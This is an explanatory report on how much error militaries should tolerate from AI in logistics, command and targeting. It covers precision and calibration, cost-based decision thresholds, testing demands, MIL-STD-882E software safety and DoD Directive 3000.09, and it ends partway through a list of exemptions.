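# How Much AI Error Should Militaries Tolerate in Logistics, Command and Targeting?

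## What does it mean to tolerate error from a military AI system?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to sort information, forecast events, draft plans and guide weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, lists logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis, cyber operations, decision support and autonomous weapons among the technology's uses. Most of this software gives answers that are probably right, so some will be wrong. An armed force that adopts it must decide how much error to accept, and whether it should accept as much in a target list as in a spare-parts forecast.

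The United States faces this choice now. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon set out to become an "AI-first" force and to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). One of its projects develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

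### Why the output is only probably right

A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. It might raise an alert whenever oil pressure falls below a fixed value, and anyone who reads the rule can predict the alert. Most current AI instead uses machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that developers run a model through many examples and correct its wrong outputs until it has learned a procedure. That procedure is stored in millions or even billions of numerical parameters, few of which have a meaning that a person could state. No set of examples covers every situation, so the model has to apply the patterns it learned to new cases, and sometimes it gets them wrong.

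Some models attach a number to this risk. An image classifier, for example, typically gives each picture a score between 0 and 1. A language model that drafts a plan usually gives no such score, though its output is also probabilistic. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) point out in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* that generative systems randomise their outputs by design, and that AI systems routinely lack techniques for reporting their own uncertainty.

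The errors can also be hard to predict. Engineers know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, so they can test around that point. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that there is usually no theory to predict where a learned model's behaviour will change abruptly, and that a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output. It advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A single error rate, even an accurate one, is an average over the test conditions, so it does not show worst-case performance.

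### Errors, thresholds and calibration

Suppose a model searches satellite photographs for missile launchers. Analysts cut the photographs into 1,000 tiles, of which 20 contain a launcher, and the model scores each tile. Someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system reports a launcher. A false positive is a report on an empty tile, and a false negative is a launcher the system fails to report.

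Precision is the share of the system's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the real launchers that it reports. Accuracy is the share of all tiles that it labels correctly. It is the most quoted figure and often the least useful. The table uses invented but plausible numbers to show how much the same model's results differ between two thresholds. The last column gives the results for a program that never reports anything.

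| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | No reports at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| False positives | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| False negatives | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Precision | 31% | 80% | none to measure |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 98.9% | 98.0% |

Raising the threshold removes 37 false alarms but misses six more launchers. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* shows the same effect with a spam filter. At a threshold of 0.9999, the filter will hardly ever misfile a legitimate email, but it will probably let real spam through. A force that wants fewer errors of one kind from a given model generally has to accept more of the other. A better model can reduce both, but someone still has to set its threshold.

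The last column shows why accuracy alone is misleading. A program that finds nothing has higher accuracy than the working model at threshold 0.5 because most tiles are empty. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack", which would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless because it would miss every attack.

Precision also falls when targets are rarer. If the same 20 launchers were spread over 10,000 tiles and the threshold stayed at 0.9, about 31 false alarms would accompany the 12 real finds. Precision would drop from 80 percent to 28 percent even though the model is unchanged. A precision figure from a test range full of targets may therefore overstate the system's precision in use, where most tiles will show empty desert.

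Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, so nine in ten of the tiles that score 0.9 should contain a launcher. The model in the table fails this test, since only 80 percent of the tiles it scores above 0.9 contain one. Real networks can also be overconfident. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a network that judged whether an image contained a vehicle and gave scores too close to zero and one. In an example from *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026), a network gave an ambiguous picture a score of 0.94 for "plane". An officer who sees 0.94 will naturally assume that about one such report in seventeen is wrong, but has no grounds for this unless somebody has checked the calibration.

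Statisticians can correct the scores afterwards, but the correction may not last. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* notes that a model can lose its calibration once conditions stop resembling those of its training, and in war the enemy works to change the conditions. Calibration is also not enough by itself. Because 20 tiles in 1,000 hold a launcher, a model that gave every tile a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone find a launcher. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore treats calibration as an addition to good predictions, not a substitute for them.

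### Logistics, command and targeting

Military logistics in the broad sense, which soldiers call sustainment, covers supply, maintenance, transport and medical support. One use of AI in logistics is to forecast part failures. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, describes software that combines engine data, structural loads and weather exposure with past maintenance logs so that crews can replace a component before it breaks. Such software can send a healthy part to the workshop (a false positive) or leave a failing one in the aircraft (a false negative).

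Command and control (C2) is the work of understanding a situation, planning, and directing forces. Some C2 AI systems only describe the situation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that merges sensor feeds into a common picture for commanders but recommends nothing. Other systems draft courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander, and can also rank them.

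The vocabulary of false positives fits planning poorly. Whether an image tile contains a launcher has a correct answer, but a plan has none to be checked against, and the commander sees only how the chosen plan turned out. Larwood and colleagues prefer to ask how likely a system is to give an "acceptable" response, which is sensible, though someone must still decide what is acceptable.

Targeting means finding, identifying, selecting and engaging what a force intends to attack. AI systems nominate targets by proposing objects, and in some armies people, for a human to approve. The American Maven Smart System uses computer vision and data integration to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says US forces reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran, where information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived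 in minutes.

Wood and colleagues recount that Israel's Lavender database ranks individuals by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat, using phone records, social media connections and changes of address. Kahn and colleagues add that its use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. By accepting those levels, commanders therefore decided how many wrongly listed people to risk.

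### Error rate, reliance and autonomy

A military AI system's error rate, people's reliance on it and its autonomy are separate things, though arguments about military AI often treat them as one. The error rate is how often the system is wrong under given conditions. Reliance is how far users act on its output without checking it independently. Autonomy is what the system may do by itself, and above all whether it acts or only advises.

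A more accurate model can lead to more harm than a less accurate one if people check its output less. This could happen with two units that both use AI to search for launchers. The first unit's model is correct in 99 reports out of 100. After months without a visible mistake, its officers approve each strike without opening the image, and over 1,000 reports they hit ten things that are not launchers. The second unit's model is correct in only 30 reports out of 100, but its analysts use the scores only to decide which image tiles to open first. They still open every tile, and they don't order a strike until a separate source confirms the find, so bad scores mostly waste their time. Autonomy doesn't explain the difference, because both systems only advise.

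The first unit's lapse is an example of automation bias, the familiar tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. When a system makes fewer errors, people can therefore become less careful about checking for the errors that remain.

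People can also rely on a system too little. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to the same authors, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own wrong judgement. Fewer machine errors would therefore not have prevented the shootdown.

Researchers do not agree on how much reliance on an AI system is too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, lists several tests that they use. Reliance may count as excessive when people accept suggestions more often than the system is right, or when they accept wrong suggestions more readily than right ones. Under a stricter test, it is excessive when bad advice spoils judgements that users would have got right alone more often than good advice corrects those they would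 have got wrong. The officers in the first unit accept every report from a system that is right 99 percent of the time. By the first and simplest test, which does not take the ten strikes into account, their reliance is excessive by only one percentage point.

Autonomy is also a separate concept, and it does not require AI. In the Department of Defense guidebook, autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way to perform it. Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades, and the early ones were comparatively simple. Autonomy also comes in degrees, as Hepworth and colleagues stress. Some Ukrainian drones, for instance, can complete an attack by themselves if jamming cuts the link to the operator.

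### Systems that advise and weapons that act

A decision support system gives information or recommendations to a person, who then decides. Under the core of the American definition, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It also warns that states are loosening the limits on where they may use these weapons and against what targets.

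The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support matters because their errors can cause harm in different ways. Once an operator has activated an autonomous weapon, a false positive can lead to an attack without any further human decision. With decision support, a person decides whether to act on the advice, and the danger lies in how that advice shapes their judgement. The ICRC, in a submission to the United Nations, accepts that well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm, provided that it supports human decisions and does not hinder or replace them. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) found that decision support raises issues that the international talks on autonomous weapons have missed or barely explored, and recommended that states consider whether it needs a separate process.

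Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. An officer who approves every recommendation still formally makes the decision, but people on the ground then face strikes that are wrong as often as the software is.

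### One standard or several

The simplest policy would be for armed forces to apply a single standard for AI error across logistics, command and control, and targeting, rather than accept different error rates and rely on AI outputs to different degrees in each. A single standard would give buyers and testers one figure to work with, and it would suit a world in which the same commercial model may draft both supply requests and strike plans. The Department of War memorandum comes close to taking a single attitude across uses, though it does not set a single number. It treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and the passage does not distinguish between an office assistant and a targeting system.

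The other simple answer is that the worse the result of a mistake, the more accuracy, testing or human review a force should demand before it acts. Wood and colleagues give the basic reason, which is that a system that only processes intelligence and one that nominates targets may make exactly the same mistakes, but their outputs differ in significance.

However, an error's consequences do not depend only on which of the three functions it occurs in. A missed crack in a helicopter's rotor can kill the crew, while a false target report that an analyst rejects wastes a minute. A graded standard therefore needs a way to set a tolerable rate for each kind of error based on its consequences.

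## How can the cost of a mistake set an acceptable error rate?

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a formula that uses the costs of two mistakes to set a threshold for acting. An armed force can act on a false report or hold back on a true one. Let C be the cost of the first mistake and M the cost of the second, each measured against what the right choice would have cost. Let p be the probability that the report is true.

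If the force acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its average loss over many such decisions is (1 − p) × C. If it holds back, its average loss is p × M. Acting leads to a smaller average loss when (1 − p) × C is less than p × M. Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + M), so the force should act when p exceeds C/(C + M).

Only the ratio between the costs matters, so nobody has to express either in dollars. The table applies the formula to three decisions, using invented costs.

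| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly (C) | Cost of wrongly holding back (M) | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an aircraft part that may be failing | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Strike a suspected target on land | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Fire at an object that may be a missile heading for a ship | 1 | 20 | about 0.05 |

The threshold also determines how much error to tolerate. Mechanics who replace parts at a 0.10 probability of failure will sometimes remove a part that has a 90% chance of being sound. They are right to do so, because missing a failure is nine times as bad as wasting a part. An officer who waits for 0.99 never strikes on a report with more than a 1% chance of being false. These limits apply to the weakest report that anyone acts on, and the average chance of error will usually be lower.

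Striking a land target and defending a ship both use force, but their thresholds are near opposite ends of the scale, and the ship's is close to the mechanic's. A single tolerable error rate for all targeting would therefore either permit far too many mistaken strikes or leave ships undefended. The ship's threshold is so low because the example assumes that a mistaken shot only wastes an interceptor over an empty sea. Where airliners fly overhead, as when the USS Vincennes shot one down in 1988, a mistaken shot could do as much harm as failing to stop an incoming missile. If both mistakes are assigned a cost of 20, the threshold rises to 0.5.

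The threshold can change a lot depending on the costs people choose. If the suspected land target is a launcher about to fire at a city, a staff might set M at 50 instead of 1, which would lower the threshold from 0.99 to 0.66. Officers who want to strike therefore have a reason to describe every target as urgent. It helps to write the costs down before any reports come in, when nobody has a particular target in mind. The law of war also forbids attacks on civilians, regardless of the formula's result.

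### What the formula takes for granted

The formula treats p as a true probability, but a model's score may not be one. Suppose that only nine in ten of the targets a model scores at 0.99 are real. With the costs in the table, an officer who trusts the score and strikes such a target incurs an expected cost of 9.9, eleven times the expected cost of 0.9 from holding back.

The formula also covers only two choices, though a force can often check further before deciding. Suppose a mechanic can inspect a doubtful part for 0.2, a fifth of the cost of a needless replacement, and the inspection is always right. Inspection is then the cheapest choice when p is between about 0.02 and 0.8. Below that range it is cheapest to leave the part alone, and above it to replace the part without inspecting it. A cheap, reliable check can therefore make a mediocre forecast useful. Human review is one such check,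 although reviewers also make errors.

### Rare targets and repeated looks

As the launcher example showed, a model's precision falls when real targets are rare. Suppose a model examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are military. It detects 90 percent of the military objects and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the others. It therefore makes 90 true reports and 495 false ones, so its precision is 90/585, or about 15 percent.

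Whether a precision of 15 percent is good enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. It is above the thresholds for replacing a part and for defending a ship, so a detector with these error rates would be acceptable for both if failing parts and incoming missiles were as rare as the targets. It falls far short of the threshold for the land strike. To reach a precision of 99 percent while still detecting 90 percent of the targets, the model would have to cut its false alarms from one in 20 civilian objects to about one in 11,000.

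Additional looks can raise precision without a better model. If a second sensor with the same error rates examined the 585 reported objects, it would keep 81 of the real targets and about 25 of the false ones, for a precision of 77 percent. Four looks in total, including the first, would raise precision above 99 percent, but the force would miss 34 of the 100 real targets.

This works only if the sensors make mistakes independently. Two copies of one model given the same picture will normally make the same mistake, so the second copy removes no false alarms. Even two different models may share a weakness if their developers trained them on the same photographs.

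Shared weaknesses also change how errors cluster. Suppose 100 helicopters each have a failing part, and forecasting software misses 2 percent of failures. If the misses are independent, about two helicopters fly with an undetected failing part. But the misses might all come from one blind spot, such as a kind of dust absent from the training data. If that dust appears in 2 percent of weeks, the software misses all 100 failing parts in those weeks and none in the others. The average error rate is 2 percent in both cases, but a force that can spare two helicopters may be unable to spare 100.

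An enemy can look for such blind spots. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) includes among its safety questions whether an adversary could make a model perform worse. A disguise that fools one drone's classifier will probably fool every drone that carries the same classifier.

### More decisions, more errors

If targeting software makes 1,000 target nominations with an error rate of 2 percent, 20 of them are wrong. Suppose a human staff working by hand would have made 50 nominations in the same period, with an error rate of 6 percent. The software's error rate is a third of the staff's, but it makes 20 errors where the staff would have made three. It also finds far more real targets, which is why forces want it. But more people may die by mistake even if a new system is more accurate than the old one.

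The threshold formula treats each decision separately and assumes that every mistake does the same damage. That may be roughly true of wasted parts until the spares run out. But twenty wrongful strikes could turn a population or an ally against the campaign when one would not. A force concerned about the total number of mistakes can cap it and divide the cap by the number of decisions to get a tolerable error rate. If commanders will accept at most two wrongful strikes in a campaign of 1,000, the tolerable rate is 0.2 percent. If the number of strikes doubles and the cap stays at two, the rate falls to 0.1 percent.

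### How much testing a low error rate requires

A tolerable error rate is of little use unless testers can show that a system meets it. The simplest test is to run independent trials and see whether the system fails any. If its true error rate is e, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 percent, that chance falls to 5 percent after about 300 trials. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 percent.

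The number of failure-free trials needed to show that a system's error rate is below a given limit is roughly three divided by that limit. That means about 300 trials for a limit of 1 percent, 3,000 for 0.1 percent, and three million for one in a million. A single failure raises the requirement for 1 percent from about 300 trials to about 470. A system that meets the requirement can still easily fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent limit, it has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

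The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent of each other. Three hundred photographs of one launcher, taken on one flight, are much closer to a single trial than to 300. To measure how often a model misses launchers, testers need 300 different launchers. If only one object in a hundred is a launcher, a realistic sample would contain 30,000 objects. Kroll and Berzins argue that performance in the field will be lower than laboratory estimates, because any data set is a limited picture of the world. The Department of Defense guidebook also warns of abrupt changes in behaviour, and a long run of successes on one side of such a change is weak evidence about performance on the other.

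A new version of a model puts much of this evidence in doubt. Running 3,000 trials at 100 a day takes a month, and the Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum allows no longer than that between a new commercial model's public release and its deployment. Testers could perhaps meet that schedule for a system that sorts supply requests, because past records contain the right answers. They would struggle with target recognition, since somebody has to establish what each object was.

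### How the Pentagon grades hazards

The American armed forces already have a method for matching the risk they tolerate to the harm a failure could cause. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, is the standard engineers use to find hazards in a military system's hardware and software and decide what to do about them.

Engineers first give each hazard a severity category based on the mishap it could lead to. They then estimate how likely the mishap is, on a scale from "frequent" to "improbable", with a separate level for hazards that designers have eliminated. An appendix offers optional numbers for the scale, expressed as frequencies per unit of exposure, such as a missile firing, a flight hour or the life of one item. The table gives the resulting risk for three of the likelihood levels.

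| Severity | Such as | Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | Improbable (below 1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A death, or a loss of $10 million or more | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | High | Serious | Medium |
| Marginal | An injury that costs working days, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Serious | Medium | Medium |
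| Negligible | An injury that costs no working days, or a loss below $100,000 | Medium | Low | Low |

On these numbers, a catastrophic mishap counts as a medium risk only if its probability is below one in a million, while a negligible one counts as a medium risk even if it happens one time in ten. The tolerable rates differ by a factor of 100,000. The top category has no upper limit, so a workshop accident that could kill one person and the loss of an airliner that could kill 300 are both rated catastrophic.

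A high risk does not bar a system from use. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, and it requires a representative of the users to agree before that authority accepts a serious or high risk. The authority considers the harm from holding back, M in the threshold formula, mainly when making this decision. The standard defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. This covers a strike on a misidentified bus fairly well, but not a launcher that the software misses and that later fires on a city, because the enemy intends those deaths. Whoever accepts the risk has to weigh that danger separately.

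The Pentagon has amended the 2012 text once. It issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023, chiefly to add the protection of civilians, according to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). The change defined civilian harm and made civilian harm mitigation an example of the requirements that a programme must identify. Hales lists no change to the tables. *Standard Practice System Safety* (GlobalSpec, 2023), an entry in a commercial standards catalogue, still showed Change 1 as the current edition in June 2026.

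Work on a successor, 882F, has gone slowly. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The Air Force would prepare 882F in stages, but only if the group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it.

### How the standard treats software

For software, engineers still assign a severity category, but instead of estimating a probability, they place the software in one of five software control categories based on how much control it has. The two categories together determine a software criticality index from 1, the most critical, to 5.

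| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hardware, and nothing can step in to prevent a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: needs a person or another system to complete its command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
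| 4. Influential: informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

"Autonomous" here describes software that controls any dangerous hardware, such as a fuel valve, and not only weapons.

The index determines the level of rigor, or how deeply engineers must analyse and test the software. At index 1 they analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 drops the analysis of the design as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no further safety work. If a programme skips the work for index 1, it must record a high risk, and its manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting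 MIL-STD-882E* (2018), from the services' joint software safety authorities, gives further guidance on these tasks.

On a plain reading, the tables can give index 2 to systems from all three military functions. In logistics, a program that forecasts cracks in helicopter rotors has catastrophic severity because a missed crack can kill a crew. It belongs in category 3 and gets index 2 if mechanics keep up their scheduled inspections and the aircraft has separate vibration sensors. In command and control, an error on a shared map of friendly units can lead troops to fire on their own side. The map gets index 2 if radio checks and identification beacons serve as independent safeguards. In targeting, a program that nominates targets for an officer to approve gets index 2 if there are several independent checks between its report and the strike.

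Without the safeguards, all three move to index 1. This could happen with no change to the software, for instance if an air force saved money by scheduling rotor inspections based solely on the forecast. A program that predicts demand for boots has no safety impact and gets index 5, so two logistics systems can differ more in index than a rotor forecast and a target nomination do.

Planning tools are harder to classify. A bad course of action harms people through many later human decisions and the enemy's actions, while the control categories fit software that leads to a mishap more directly. "Influential" is perhaps the nearest label, but it understates the role of a tool whose ranking the staff always follows.

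The standard also gives example criteria for rating the risk of a software defect by the number of barriers between the defect and a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high if no independent interlock remains, serious if one barrier remains, medium if two remain and low if three remain. A human action counts as a barrier just as an interlock does, so an officer who approves every nomination without reading it could lower the assessed risk without lowering the actual risk.

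### Why software gets no failure probability

The Department of Defense holds that the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. Hardware wears out, so engineers can run a thousand bearings until they break and predict fairly well how long the next thousand will last. A fault in conventional software is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the wrong input arrives. Developers also write most military software for one application, so one program's record is a poor guide to the next. The department's standard therefore grades the effort put into finding faults and sets no failure rate.

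Other standards do use numbers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that a safety integrity level expresses performance as the probability that a safety function fails on demand. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) acknowledges that both the Pentagon standard and DO-178C, the equivalent for aviation software, avoid failure rates. It still lists target rates from other industries, arguing that AI designers need at least a rough idea of how reliable their systems have to be.

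That argument is stronger for machine learning than for older software. Testers can run a trained image classifier on 3,000 labelled pictures and count its mistakes, even though nobody can read its parameters. Engineers can read a conventional program but have no sensible way to assign it a failure rate. Although the classifier's error count holds only for conditions like those of the test, a commander needs it and cannot get it from a criticality index, because a target-nomination program at index 2 might be wrong in two reports out of 100 or in 20.

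### Where machine learning strains the standard

The software rules are older than the current wave of machine learning. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a set of conference slides, traces them to a 2010 Pentagon handbook and a NATO publication on munitions software. The Navy engineer Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, quotes the cover letter of a January 2021 draft of 882F, which called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The letter criticized safety analysis for having long assumed that software is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same response to the same input. Many classifiers are in fact deterministic once trained, but engineers cannot work out from a model's internals how it will respond to a new input, which is a harder problem.

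This matters most at index 1. Reviewers of conventional software can read the code and test whether each condition in it affects the result as it should. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) point out that these methods do not work on a trained model, and that testing every possible input would take far too long even for a small one. They conclude that it is probably impossible to apply the full level of rigor to a machine-learning function at index 1.

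Nagy and Sivapragasam advise lowering the software's autonomy. If a function could cause a catastrophe, engineers should add independent safeguards until it qualifies for category 3, where index 2 applies and code analysis is no longer required. This advice is sound to the extent that the safeguards are real, but the model is as opaque at index 2 as at index 1. They also concede that category 3 is hard to reach, because in many applications the AI is the only system that examines the data. Index 2 still requires a design analysis, and they ask what that could mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network.

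They tried their approach on a hypothetical system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages. The robots follow satellite navigation until they near the recipient, when an image-recognition network takes over. Other people in the street look much like the recipient, and they class delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap. The system closely resembles a guided weapon. In their table of everyone with a stake in such systems, the user assumes that the AI is safe, while the programme manager is under pressure to meet the military requirement and accepts the risk.

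Kroll and Berzins see a deeper difficulty. Engineers verify software by comparing what it does with a specification of what it should do, but a learned model has no explicit specification. Its developers never write down the correct response to each situation. They choose a data set and a training objective, which only imply what the model should do. One partial answer is to set hard bounds on the model's behaviour and prove that anything within them is safe. For example, a drone's software could block every attack outside a marked area, whatever its classifier's output. Kroll and Berzins caution that such proofs rest on assumptions that are difficult to validate. In this example, somebody would have to be sure that the marked area contained no civilians.

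Safety engineers have begun to fill the gap with separate guidance. Green describes a scheme by Nagy with fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI across five stages, from requirements to testing. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, worked on a version for Army aviation that accounts for how much people are involved. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, present a Pentagon training course that teaches engineers to combine 882E with guidance on machine learning, including a criticality index for AI functions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* notes an earlier adaptation of 882E outside the armed forces, for commercial language models. That adaptation needed new severity categories because such models can cause kinds of harm that the original categories did not cover.

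### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Some safety engineers object to judging safety by failure rates at all. Green relays lessons from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including that reliable software is not necessarily safe and that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety. In *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, a thesis Leveson supervised, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) add that a risk matrix tends to overlook any hazard that nobody can quantify. They favour System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for dangerous interactions across a whole system, including the people in it.

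An STPA study begins with the losses that its users want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. They identify when each command in the diagram would be unsafe, for instance because someone gives it too late or not at all. Finally, they work out scenarios that could lead to those unsafe commands.

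The method could find a danger in target nomination that no error rate would reveal. Suppose a model correctly identifies a launcher in a photograph, an analyst confirms it, and an officer approves the strike six hours later. By then the launcher has driven away and a bus is in its place. Neither the model nor the analyst made an error, so an error rate of zero would not have saved the passengers. The unsafe command is approving a strike based on an old picture, and a simple remedy is for the system to withdraw any nomination after a fixed time.

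Gregorian and Yoo keep the severity categories of the Pentagon's matrix but replace the probability of a mishap with a rating of how well the designers have guarded against it. Design changes rate above devices that detect and respond to a problem, which rate above training and procedures. Gregorian and Yoo tried the method on a future military helicopter. With this method, engineers do not have to invent probabilities, but the ratings still depend on judgement, and two teams could reasonably disagree about them. The ratings also cannot replace the threshold formula. To decide whether a report's score of 0.9 is high enough to act on, an officer still needs to know the costs of both mistakes and needs someone to have checked the score's calibration.

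## What do US rules require of each function?

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that it kept the core of the earlier policy. The directive applies only to weapons, so most logistics and command software falls outside it. For weapons, it sets a procedure rather than a tolerable error rate, and the procedure is more demanding when the weapon, not a person, selects the target.

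### Who selects the target

An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The semi-autonomous system may search for potential targets, track them, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that the operator still decides what to engage.

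A specific target group has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a category such as all tanks of a certain model. An operator who sends a weapon after six tanks in a drone's video feed has therefore selected a target group, while one who sends it to look for any tank of that model has left the selection to the weapon.

The boundary is less sharp for homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch. The Department of Defense classes them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. Nobody has to state that probability, and the directive sets no minimum below which a missile would stop counting as semi-autonomous. For the same missile, the probability might be 0.99 against a column alone in the desert and 0.7 on a road full of civilian trucks.

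Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define this phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

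The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. A Pentagon official suggested otherwise in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying the directive's position is that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not support this, because it defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further operator action and creates a process for approving them. The official may have meant current practice. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also knew of no official statement that the country had not.

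### Two reviews by senior officials

Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, when forces receive it for operational use. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A working group from across the department supports them. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the group assembles the paperwork and the senior reviewers still make the decision.

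To pass the first review, a weapon must be able to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends and, if it cannot, stop or obtain more operator input. Its design and planned use must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Government lawyers must have completed a preliminary legal review.

At the second review, officials require evidence that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could cause failures, which is a sensible precaution against a loss of calibration.

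US rules for autonomous weapons already require more evidence when an error could do more harm. Test plans must aim for a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", and the assessment before fielding must meet the same condition. But the directive gives no method for converting those consequences into an error rate or a number of trials, so reviewers could ask for either 300 or 3,000 trials without a failure and still comply with it.

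A new version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. It is unclear how this applies to retraining. For example, monthly retraining on new pictures of the same tanks could change a classifier's error rate without obviously changing the weapon's purpose. Either way, testers must check that changes made after initial operational testing have not degraded critical safety features.

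In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver applies only to the reviews, so the separate duties to test the weapon and preserve human judgment remain. Section 1061 of the defense authorization law for fiscal 2026 increases congressional oversight of such weapons, according to Lawfare.

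### Which weapons need no senior review

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior reviews, though not from testing or legal review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, and fire only at materiel.
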